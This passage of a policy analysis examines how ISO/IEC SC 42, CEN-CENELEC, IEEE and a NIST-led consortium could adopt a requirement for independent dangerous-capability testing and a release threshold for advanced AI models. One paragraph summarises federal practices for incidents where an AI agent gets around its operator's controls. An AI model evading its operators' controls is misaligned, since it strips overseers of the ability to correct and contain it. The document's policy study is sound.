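Project editors, who maintain a draft's text and incorporate agreed changes, may affect its wording more than a chair does. When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, the United Kingdom supplied them for four, Germany and France for two each, and India, Japan and China for one each. None came from the American delegation, even though ANSI ran the secretariat. This is fairly good evidence against treating SC 42 as an American committee, but weaker evidence against corporate influence, because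 the list gives the editors' national bodies and not their employers. An editor from the German delegation may work for an American company.

The voting rules also make it hard for either country to control the outcome. If SC 42 had 47 participating members, as JTC 1 does, and all of them voted, 12 votes against would exceed the one-quarter limit and block part (b). The United States or China would therefore need 11 allies to block it. EU countries could probably reach 12 alone if their national bodies voted together. Each body now decides its own position, but EUbusiness reports that the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law includes stronger EU coordination in international standards work. A coordinated European group could block a threshold it considered too weak. To get a strict one adopted, it would still need at least 32 of the 47 votes in favour and fewer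 than 12 against, so it would have to persuade many countries that EU law doesn't reach.

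## Writing a requirement the body can accept

Winning the vote only helps if the body's rules allow it to publish the text. ISO and IEC exclude some wording altogether. A European standard that the Commission has requested must match the law it supports, while IEEE leaves most of the choice to the people who start a project. Competition law applies at all of these bodies.

### Laws and limits in an ISO text

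In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The 2018 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which sets the drafting rules, defines a requirement as a verifiable criterion that a user must meet in full before claiming to follow the standard. If SC 42 wrote that a developer "shall not release" a model above a threshold, the developer could still release the model but could no longer claim to meet the standard. A 2021 edition has replaced the 2018 one, and the 2026 procedures cite clauses on legal matters, options and performance that have the same numbers as in the 2018 edition.

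Under the drafting rules, a standard must not include "legal or statutory requirements". According to guidance from ISO (2019), its editors reject any "explicit requirement or recommendation to comply with any specific law", and its management board allows no exceptions. A standard may still require an organization to list the laws that apply to it or to document how it meets them.

ISO once had to correct its own model standard for rice, which shows committees how to draft. The 2016 version required exporters to keep pesticide residues and other contaminants within the importing country's legal limits. A 2017 amendment instead required exporters to have a procedure for identifying those limits, and left the duty to comply with them to the law.

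Another draft discussed in the guidance said that a "notified body" had to approve a calculation. Notified bodies are organizations that EU countries appoint to assess products, so ISO told the committee to move the point into a note about the European Union. Part (a) of the example requirement would meet the same objection if it called for an evaluator licensed under one country's scheme, so it should define evaluators by their competence and independence instead. A different draft described a crash-test dummy as intended for "worldwide regulatory use". ISO objected because the phrase could seem to limit who might use the standard. Supporters of part (a) may hope that legislators will adopt it, but they should not say so in the text.

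SC 42 can still set its own limit, and ISO standards in other fields contain many numerical limits. But it can't order developers to obey a limit in a particular jurisdiction's law.

Any limit a standard sets must be testable, because the drafting rules allow only "those requirements that can be verified" and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also forbid requirements on a product's reliability that no known test can check in a reasonably short time. A ban on models with "dangerous biological capabilities" would be too vague unless the standard named a test and a score. If the test questions have to stay secret, an evaluator can still check one model's score, but the committee would need a way to show that evaluators with different questions reach the same result.

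The drafting rules also favour performance requirements over design requirements. A standard for tables should specify the load a table must bear rather than require four wooden legs. Part (b) fits this preference well because it concerns what a model can do, while a limit on the computing power used in training would fit less well. The rules also usually favour tests on the finished product over requirements for how it is made, which helps part (a).

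### The test of global relevance

ISO and IEC want their standards to be usable in as many markets as possible. Under Annex G of ISO/IEC's 2026 procedures, a committee should, before proposing a project, consider whether one solution could work worldwide, either alone or with a few options for different markets. If neither is feasible, the project "should not proceed as an International Standard".

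Annex G allows options for two kinds of difference. Essential differences, such as climate or mains voltage, are permanent. Market differences, which include differences in legislation, are supposed to fade over time. The committee must justify its options, keep them few and treat them as equally valid. SC 42 could therefore offer two thresholds for part (b) if governments disagreed about the right one. But a developer might choose the looser threshold wherever the law allowed it and still claim to meet the standard.

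A government that opposes part (b) can object on grounds of global relevance long before the final ballot. It might argue that countries will never agree on a threshold, or that a limit only a few American models exceed would distort the market. Supporters could answer that the limit applies to every developer and concerns a danger that crosses borders. They could also open a preliminary work item, which lets a committee explore a subject before anyone formally proposes a standard. Older guidance from CEN on ISO's policy recommends a technical specification where differences between markets seem likely to last.

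### European standards and the law behind them

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can cite a harmonised standard only if the standard "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover". For AI standards, the Commission checks that the text accurately reflects the AI Act. Annex ZA to the standard lists which clauses are meant to cover which legal requirements. If the drafters leave out part of a legal requirement, the standard can't give a presumption of conformity for that part. They may add demands that go beyond the law, but those bring no legal advantage.

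The EU law behind a standard largely determines its subject and minimum content. The AI Act even appears in the title of EN 18286, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". ISO's editors would presumably reject such a title.

The clauses look more like ISO's because CEN and CENELEC use closely related drafting rules. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC took the definition of "substantial modification" from the AI Act but replaced a reference to a chapter of the Act with "applicable regulatory requirements". The drafters also changed "may" to "can" in several legal definitions because "may" expresses permission in a standard.

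Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by testing them as an attacker would. A recital allows either internal or independent external testing, while part (a) requires an outside tester. The Commission can order restrictions on an individual model, but the Act sets no general capability threshold above which developers may not sell a model. A standard written to support Article 55 could include most of the testing in part (a), but part (b) would have little legal basis.

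### IEEE's choice of subjects

At IEEE, the people who want a standard submit a project authorization request with its title, scope and purpose. A review committee examines the request, and the Standards Board decides whether to approve it. The project has to fall within IEEE's technical field, but no government has to request it, and IEEE applies no test quite like Annex G.

IEEE has used this freedom to publish standards on subjects that a committee of national bodies might find too vague or contentious. IEEE 7010 covers the effects of AI on human well-being, and IEEE 7014 covers systems that imitate empathy. So a proposer could probably start a project on either part of the example requirement. But IEEE's rules keep prices and other commercial terms out of its standards, and its standards carry a notice that meeting them does not ensure compliance with the law.

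### What four standards require on acceptable risk

Part (b) is a decision about how much risk is too much. Existing standards on AI management and design cover the same question for AI in general.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people and society, and to decide how to treat the risks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the organization must compare its risks with criteria. Speeki, which sells compliance services, says that these criteria follow the organization's own appetite for risk and that the standard prescribes no particular method. A company with a large appetite for risk can therefore accept more risk than a cautious one and still be certified.

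EN 18286 requires a provider to run a system for complying with the AI Act. The October 2025 draft defines quality as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, whereas ISO's general quality standard also counts customer expectations. To show that it meets a legal requirement, the provider may use harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of fall detectors relies on an internal method based on a thorough risk assessment. The draft mentions independent expert review as one possible way to check risks to fundamental rights, but only in a note, which creates no requirement.

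**prEN 18228** covers risk management and is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and says the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A provider must set objective criteria for accepting each risk that remains after safeguards, and for accepting all of them together. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider sets them. National bodies received the draft for enquiry in 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the public comment period in Germany as 11 September to 11 November.

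IEEE 7000 sets out a process for engineers to identify the values a system might affect, turn those values into requirements and trace the requirements through the design. It covers how to reach and record a decision about an ethical risk, but does not set how much risk is acceptable. A related standard, IEEE 7001, defines numbered levels of transparency for autonomous systems that an assessor can test, but does not specify which level a given system must reach.

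| Standard | Risks to whom or what? | Who decides what is acceptable? | Does it set a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | The organization, individuals and society | The organization | No |
| **EN 18286** (October 2025 draft) | Health, safety and fundamental rights, as the AI Act requires | The provider, within the law | No |
| **prEN 18228** (2026 draft) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider, using objective criteria | No |
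| **IEEE 7000** | Values of the people a system affects | The organization, after consulting them | No |

The host jurisdiction clearly affected whose risks count. Because of EU law, the European drafts focus more on harm to people and cannot use the company's own interests as a measure. But none of the four documents sets a limit, whether its publisher is in Geneva, Brussels or New York.

That doesn't prove these bodies would refuse one. The standards cover products from hiring software to fall detectors, so no single level of risk would suit them all. A standard for a particular danger can be stricter. For example, EU legislation limits how much lead may leach from a toy, and the European standard EN 71-3 gives manufacturers test methods for checking it. Part (b) could work the same way, with legislators choosing the threshold and a standards body writing the test.

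The European risk draft also contains something close to a rule against release. A note says that checking conformity includes checking that the system's overall remaining risk is acceptable. If a system fails the criteria its provider set, the provider can't properly claim to meet the standard. This is weaker than part (b), because the provider chooses the criteria, but it connects a test result with the decision whether to put the system on the market.

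The draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are new, so a developer could argue that it need not use the latest ones. But the draft's definition of foreseeable misuse includes intentional misuse, which should cover someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack.

### Why the Commission wanted separate standards

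ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty", from a template that ISO uses for all its management standards. Under that definition, a missed sales target is a risk, and an unexpected profit can be one too. The AI Act, however, addresses harm to people. An organization that judged the commercial danger to be small could manage its risks well in ISO's sense while selling a system that treats job applicants unfairly.

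In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for standards that address risks to individuals, apply to AI systems and products, and give requirements clear enough to check. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organization, so a company can hold a certificate for how it manages AI even if one of its products would fail the AI Act's tests for accuracy or human oversight.

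European companies can reasonably complain about duplication, because a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must do further work for EN 18286. Two annexes of the standard's 2025 draft map its clauses onto ISO standards to reduce that burden. The Commission's objection still seems sound on risk, because a voluntary standard that lets a company base its criteria on its own objectives is a poor substitute for a law that protects other people.

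The Commission did not reject all international work. The European committee has also been working with ISO and IEC on a standard for AI system logging. Adam Leon Smith notes that this draft had reached consensus when the "home-grown" EN 18286 went to enquiry ahead of it. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) records that CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard. Adoption alone does not give it a presumption of conformity, so European companies can now choose between two management standards with different legal uses.

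### Projects on advanced AI

The SC 42 project closest to part (a) is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a joint specification on red teaming. It could give evaluators a common procedure for attacking a model and reporting what they find, but a specification about how to test does not settle who must test or which results should prevent a release.

IEEE has authorized projects on safeguards and controls for AI models (P3395) and on evaluating AI risk and safety (P3396). Either might provide definitions or methods for part (a), though neither title mentions a capability threshold.

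CEN and CENELEC, in Brussels, have given priority to work on the AI Act's high-risk systems. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 define providers to include developers of general-purpose models, but their requirements are written for AI systems with an intended purpose. A general-purpose model has a very wide range of purposes, so the example requirement would need a new text, or at least a substantial addition to prEN 18228, the draft on risk.

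### Competition law and the companies in the room

Which competition law applies to a standards body depends more on the markets its standards affect than on where it is based. American and EU law both apply to agreements made abroad if they affect domestic competition enough, and Swiss law is similar. If SC 42 agreed in Geneva on a threshold that kept models off the American market, a company that lost sales could sue in an American court.

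In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held a standards body liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even though the body gained nothing. An executive at a maker of boiler safety devices was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the relevant part of the boiler code. When Hydrolevel began competing with his company, he and the subcommittee's chairman worked out a question for the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then prepared the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe, and the company's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's devices.

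The makers of steel conduit in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, a private standard that many American states and cities adopt as law. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by four votes. The steel companies argued that American law protected them because they were really lobbying governments, but the Court held that this protection did not cover their conduct inside a private association.

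A company could face a similar claim if it packed an IEEE ballot to block part (a) or to impose a threshold that only a rival's model exceeded. The Hydrolevel case is especially relevant to part (a), because the standards body itself might have to pay damages if a few large developers chose the approved evaluators or helped to write unfavourable interpretations about a small rival's tests.

Congress reduced this danger for the bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which tells courts to weigh the benefits and harms of standards work under the "rule of reason" instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can also limit its liability to a claimant's actual loss, rather than the usual three times that loss. The Act covers American and international bodies whose procedures are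 open, balanced and based on consensus. It doesn't protect participating companies, and it excludes agreements to set prices or divide markets.

The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, also reassure companies that an agreement on a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can obtain the standard on fair terms. If an agreement misses one of these conditions, the companies have to assess its effects, but it is not automatically illegal. In 2010 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of a complaint by EMC Development, a Swedish company that argued the European cement standard shut out its new product.

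### Is part (b) a joint refusal to sell?

An opponent could describe part (b) as an agreement among rivals to keep certain products off the market. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court similarly wrote that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts tolerate such agreements when they rest on technical merit and fair procedures, because buyers benefit from safe and compatible products.

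The risk would grow if leading developers promised each other to follow the threshold. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers would stop some work on a model after it failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle. Developers would also run a risk if they shared planned release dates while negotiating a threshold, since rivals can use that information to avoid competing.

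Safety alone is a weak antitrust defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. Instead of arguing that competition between AI companies has gone too far, developers would do better to argue that a threshold gives buyers reliable information about a model, or that they could not sell safe models without a common test.

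Several precautions would strengthen the defence:

- Let each developer decide on its own whether to follow the standard.
- Base the threshold on a published procedure that applies equally to all models, and record the technical reasons for it.
- Include customers, independent researchers and smaller developers in the group, and let a developer challenge a result.
- Keep release dates, prices and customers out of the discussion.

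In the EU, companies could also argue that the benefits of a restriction outweigh the loss of competition. They would have to show that the restriction is necessary, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits and that competition remains. Preventing a serious cyberattack would benefit many people who never buy the model, and it is uncertain how far the law would count the benefit to them. The guidelines have a chapter on sustainability agreements that takes some wider benefits into account, but it was not written for AI.

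The safest course is for a legislature to impose the threshold, because companies that obey a legal duty have not agreed among themselves to refuse sales. Without such a law, companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the European Commission for informal guidance. An open, voluntary standard with a sound test would probably survive a legal challenge, but a private agreement among three or four leading developers would be far harder to defend, wherever they signed it.

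### The example requirement, rewritten for each body

For SC 42, a workable text might read:

> The organization shall have an independent evaluator test each model for the cyber and biological capabilities in Annex A before making it available. The organization shall define in advance the results that would prevent release and shall document how it applied them.

This keeps nearly all of part (a). An auditor can check it in any country, and Annex A can name the kinds of capability without printing hazardous questions. Part (b) loses its common threshold, so a developer could set its own threshold so high that no model would reach it. The committee could add a note that threshold values can be found in applicable legislation, which ISO's guidance expressly permits. It could also try to set a common limit in a separate technical specification once evaluators agree on a test.

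A version for CEN-CENELEC would follow the risk draft:

> Before placing a model on the Union market or putting it into service, the provider shall have an independent evaluator test it for the capabilities in Annex A. The provider shall set objective criteria for acceptable risk and shall not place the model on the market or put it into service if the remaining risk does not meet them.

The second sentence restores the ban on release, though the provider still chooses the level. "Putting into service" includes a developer's own use of a system in the EU, so the text could also apply to models that a company keeps for itself. Both terms refer only to the EU, so a developer could release the model in the United States, or use it there internally, without breaching the clause. If the Commission requested the standard to support the AI Act as it stands, the drafters might also have to accept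 competent internal testing as an alternative to an outside evaluator.

IEEE could publish something closer to the original:

> An independent evaluator shall assign each model a capability level from 0 to 4, using the procedure in Clause 6. A developer that claims conformance with this standard shall not release a model at level 4.

This version keeps the outside evaluator and a common threshold, and it has no territorial limit. The working group would have to define level 4 clearly enough for different evaluators to agree on whether a model has reached it, and the voters would include companies whose next model might reach it. The text would have no EU legal requirement behind it and no endorsement from national standards bodies. A developer with a level 4 model could release it and stop claiming conformance, unless a customer, insurer or government had made the standard a condition of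 doing business.

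## Working through a NIST-led consortium

NIST can publish guidance on either part of the example requirement without holding a ballot. Members of its consortium contribute expertise, data, models or meeting space, but a developer that dislikes a draft cannot vote against it or appeal to a council like ISO's. Someone proposing the requirement has to persuade the agency's officials and the administration they work for.

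### The contract members sign

Members sign a CRADA, a type of contract that Congress created so that federal laboratories could work with outsiders. The law, reproduced in GovInfo's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, allows the laboratory to supply staff, equipment and other resources but not to pay its partners. A small evaluator that helps NIST for a year therefore has to cover its own salaries, which will probably cost far more than the $1,000 fee in the 2023 agreement.

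The 2023 agreement gives NIST final authority over the consortium's work. If Anthropic and Apollo Research, both early members, agreed on wording for part (a) and NIST preferred something weaker, NIST's version would prevail. NIST could also adopt a strong version that most of the developers opposed.

Members should read the terms on publication before they share anything. The CRADA law lets an agency withhold research results for up to five years if they would be confidential business information had a company produced them. This could protect test questions, but it could also keep an embarrassing result from the public. NIST warns applicants, however, that it will not treat anything in their letters of interest as proprietary.

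The 2023 agreement does not cover national-security testing. Members can use the consortium to work out how to measure a model's biological capabilities for part (a), but a developer that wants the government to test an unreleased model for those capabilities needs a separate agreement with NIST's AI centre.

NIST can also propose amendments, and members must accept them to stay in the consortium. Each member makes that choice alone, whereas in a standards body a large minority can often block a rule change. A member that leaves loses access to the work, and the consortium continues without it.

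Two other clauses concern foreign interests. The first lets NIST terminate a member's agreement if a foreign owner takes control of the organization, so an American evaluator bought by a French company could lose its place halfway through a project. The second keeps the ordinary export-control rules in force, so members still need any licence those rules require.

### Partners under foreign control

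The CRADA law favours American companies but does not bar foreign ones. In Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994), the law requires laboratory directors to prefer US-based businesses that agree to manufacture any resulting products substantially in the United States. When a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director must also consider, "as appropriate", whether the foreign government concerned lets Americans enter similar agreements. Directors must also give special consideration to small firms.

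President Reagan's 1987 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), adds to these checks. Agencies negotiating with foreign-controlled partners must consult the US Trade Representative and consider whether the other country offers Americans comparable access, protects intellectual property, and, for sensitive technology, has adequate export controls.

The manufacturing preference makes little difference to a group writing test methods, because such a group may never produce an invention. Reciprocity matters more, though a British evaluator should satisfy it easily, since the British and American governments already test models together. NIST would have ample grounds to refuse a Chinese developer, even one that is not on the Entity List.

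### The terms in 2026

NIST rewrote the contract in 2026. Foreign organizations can still join after screening, but individuals cannot, according to NIST's answers to applicants. The agency selects organizations on a first-come, first-served basis and expects to review new applications about twice a year.

Each member must name everyone who contributes, including anyone who helps informally or briefly. To add a name, the member must ask NIST to amend the contract, and the new person cannot take part until NIST returns the signed amendment. If a developer's biosecurity specialist wants a colleague to check a question about viruses, the developer must first have the colleague added to the contract, even if she never speaks to NIST or another member. These rules largely solve a problem standards bodies had after the Huawei listing, when participants often did not know who employed the others,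 but they delay members who need an expert at short notice.

The amended agreement also restricts what members may say about the consortium. They can use a set paragraph, which describes the consortium's purpose as promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and repost announcements if the original source is NIST. NIST says that further public statements "should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if members go beyond the set wording. A member planning an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance.

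The restriction covers statements about the consortium, so a member could presumably still campaign for part (b) in its own name, but it could not easily tell the public that NIST had rejected part (b), or why. That is a disadvantage for a non-profit whose influence depends on publicity. In the 2023 notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The joining page, updated in October 2026, repeats that sentence almost word for word but omits "open and transparent".

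### How a change of government changed the work

The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The notice tied the consortium to that order and to NIST's risk framework, and gave particular attention to "the most advanced AI systems". The consortium's planned work included benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm and guidance on red teaming. The new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was to run it.

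NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) records more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024. MeriTalk reports that the consortium's members included state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That March, Will Knight reported in WIRED that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. It no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and it dropped work on labelling AI-generated content. NIST asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and asked one group for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

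In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that by December 2025 CAISI was working on seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan.

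NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026. The renaming notice (NIST, 2026) refers to "the development and use of AI", whereas the founding notice referred to "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing trend away from safety. NIST told existing members to sign an amendment and expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

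The consortium now works through six task groups, which cover the annotation of AI risks, evaluation methods, the limitations of generative AI, documentation, chemical and biological security, and zero drafts on testing. Comparing the expertise NIST asked members to bring in 2023 with its October 2026 list shows more precisely what changed.

| Subject | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI** | On the list of expertise | Dropped |
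| **Fairness** | On the list | Dropped, though one task group covers bias in generative AI |
| **Red teaming** | On the list, with guidance planned | Dropped from the list, though one task group studies susceptibility to attack |
| **Authenticating digital content** | Guidance planned | No task group of its own |
| **Security vulnerabilities** | Not listed separately | Added |
| **Measurement and testing** | On the list | Kept, and now the main work |
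| **Chemical and biological security** | A task group | Restarted |

The example requirement fared better in this than many other safety projects. Anyone seeking a standard on discrimination in hiring software lost most of the consortium's support, while chemical and biological testing has a group again. The cyber half of part (a) has no group of its own, but the group on evaluation methods could take it up.

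The change in wording still affects how a member can argue for the requirement. In 2023 a member could say that it served the consortium's stated purpose. Now the member would do better to present outside testing as a measurement problem or a matter of national security, but would find it hard to present a ban on release as either.

### Changes since September 2026

By October 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's preferred term. It still worked on dangerous capabilities, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the centre's evaluations. It also gives the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"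 and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

That month the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers monitoring, shutting down the activity, checking containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government. It functions as a safety document, though it isn't called one, and it shows that under this administration such documents take the form of federal advice that companies may ignore.

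According to NIST, the centre has also asked for comments on SP 2400-801, a draft about measuring "uplift", until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. Evaluators testing for biological capabilities need to measure this, so the draft is probably the best current opportunity for part (a). Anyone may comment, including people whose organizations have not joined the consortium.

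The centre itself looks less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

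The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped. The centre still publishes guidance, such as the October practices and the uplift draft. But outsiders need the reports on individual models more, because they cannot otherwise tell whether a developer released a model after a worrying result.

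### Guidance and zero drafts

The AI Risk Management Framework predates the consortium. NIST published it in January 2023, after Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the context and the risks), measure, and manage. Organizations choose how much of the framework to use and what level of risk to accept.

The NIST framework nevertheless contains a sentence close to part (b). It advises that when a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage them. NIST published this without a dispute over thresholds because it set none, so a developer that decides its model's risk is acceptable can release the model and still follow the framework.

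NIST came closer to the example requirement in July 2024 with a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1. It advised developers to measure how much a model could help with serious misuse and to make sure they were managing that risk before deployment. Industry could comment on the draft, and SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, did so in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before the change of administration.

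More recent drafts focus on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers running benchmarks, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers designing evaluations for particular uses. Both would help outside evaluators test competently. Measurement is NIST's traditional work, and governments of either party find it easier to support than limits on products.

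NIST gives private standards bodies zero drafts that are meant to be "as thorough as possible", according to its announcement, but the drafts have no special status in those bodies. If the American delegation brought a draft on testing to SC 42, other countries could rewrite it.

The first complete draft still has an advantage because it settles the structure and many of the definitions, and delegates with other jobs may prefer correcting it to starting again. If a zero draft required evaluators to be independent of the developer, opponents would have to get that requirement removed. NIST would first have to remove references to American law, and probably the term "super intelligence", since SC 42 already has its own AI vocabulary.

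### Testing agreements with developers

The centre's agreements with developers, which are separate from the consortium, come closest to putting part (a) into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. These gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic*. The institute planned to tell the companies what it found and suggest improvements.

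In 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these cover testing before and after deployment, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions. The arrangement's survival through a change of president is a point in its favour, but the new administration chose the terms.

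A developer that signs has its model tested by an outside body before release, as part (a) requires. But a developer can decline to sign, and the centre has no power to delay a model that does badly. The centre is also an odd choice as the only evaluator for a worldwide rule, because NIST wants it to track competition with China and a Chinese developer might not trust its results. It has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro without needing the developer's cooperation, since anyone can download the weights.

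The centre also works with companies that build tests, and it signed a CRADA with Scale AI in February 2025. The first result came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran it on roughly 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions accurately. The best model reached about 67%. Models often answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

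The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This is one answer to the problem of secret tests, but it requires trusting whoever holds the questions. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a standard based on part (a) would need to specify whether a company partly owned by a developer counts as an outside evaluator. DualChem's scores also don't show where to set the threshold in part (b), because a correct answer to a chemistry question may help a pharmacist as well as a poisoner.

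### The example requirement at NIST

Any consortium member could propose part (a), most naturally in the chemical and biological security group. Outside organizations could make the same proposal in their comments on the uplift draft. The Commerce Secretary or the White House could also ask NIST to work on it, which might be the quickest route.

NIST's leadership could block the text by declining to include it, and the Commerce Department could do so by changing the centre's instructions. Congress could block it through the budget or a new law. No single company has a formal veto, but the leading developers have considerable practical influence because the centre needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. If they all threatened to end their agreements, officials would have to decide whether the voluntary guidance was worth losing that access.

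A version that NIST might accept could read:

> Before releasing a model, developers should have a qualified independent evaluator measure how much it helps users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They should decide in advance which results would lead them to delay release, and record how they applied that decision.

The first sentence keeps most of part (a) but replaces "must" with "should". NIST could put that sentence in guidance, or in a zero draft if it wanted another body to make it a requirement. The centre could also write the test into its agreements, which would bind the developers that signed, for as long as both sides kept to the terms.

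Part (b) has almost no chance of becoming a common limit. NIST does not regulate AI developers and cannot forbid a release, and the present administration has told the centre to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Officials who argue against a threshold in Brussels are unlikely to recommend the same one at home. An administration alarmed by a serious incident might think differently. NIST could then publish a recommended threshold much faster than SC 42, because it would need nobody else's vote.

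### Speed and expertise against political control

One argument for working through NIST is that its staff can test models before release, which most standards experts will never be able to do, and work with security agencies that can recognize a dangerous result. The consortium also brings together the leading developers, critics and academics. NIST can publish a draft, collect comments and revise it within months. AI 800-1 went from first to second draft in about six months, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years from a justification study to publication.

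The record on speed is mixed. The consortium assembled its members within about three months of the founding notice but then largely stalled between administrations. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership. Part of the reason may be money, since the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that no existing federal institution has the combination of flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. It proposes a new national laboratory.

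The consortium's dependence on one administration is the more serious weakness. Between 2023 and 2026 its purpose, subjects and member contracts all changed, and the members had no vote on the changes. Some people quoted in the Associated Press story think moving the centre closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, and the halt in publishing model reports makes the second hard to rule out.

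Congress may establish the centre in law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to do so by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but the next Commerce Secretary might still be able to change its priorities.

Supporters of part (a) can partly protect their work by putting it in a zero draft and handing the draft over early. If SC 42 adopted a testing standard based on NIST's text, a later administration could withdraw the American guidance and tell its officials to oppose the standard, but it could not repeal the standard.

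## Making a standard binding in the European Union

Companies can ignore NIST's guidance without having to explain why. In the European Union, private associations write and own the harmonised standards, but EU legislators have attached consequences to not following them. A company that doesn't follow one must show in some other way that it meets the law, and for a few products it must also hire an outside assessor.

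### From request to legal effect

Regulation 1025/2012 sets out most of the procedure:

1. **Request.** The European Commission names the legal requirements that it wants standards to cover and sets a deadline. EU governments vote on the request in a committee before it goes out.
2. **Acceptance.** CEN, CENELEC or the telecoms body ETSI has a month to accept or refuse.
3. **Drafting.** Experts write the text and national standards bodies vote on it.
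4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the result against the request and the law.
5. **Citation.** The Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the Official Journal, usually without the text. It can exclude clauses that it considers inadequate.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** An authority that thinks a complying product breaks the law now has to prove it.

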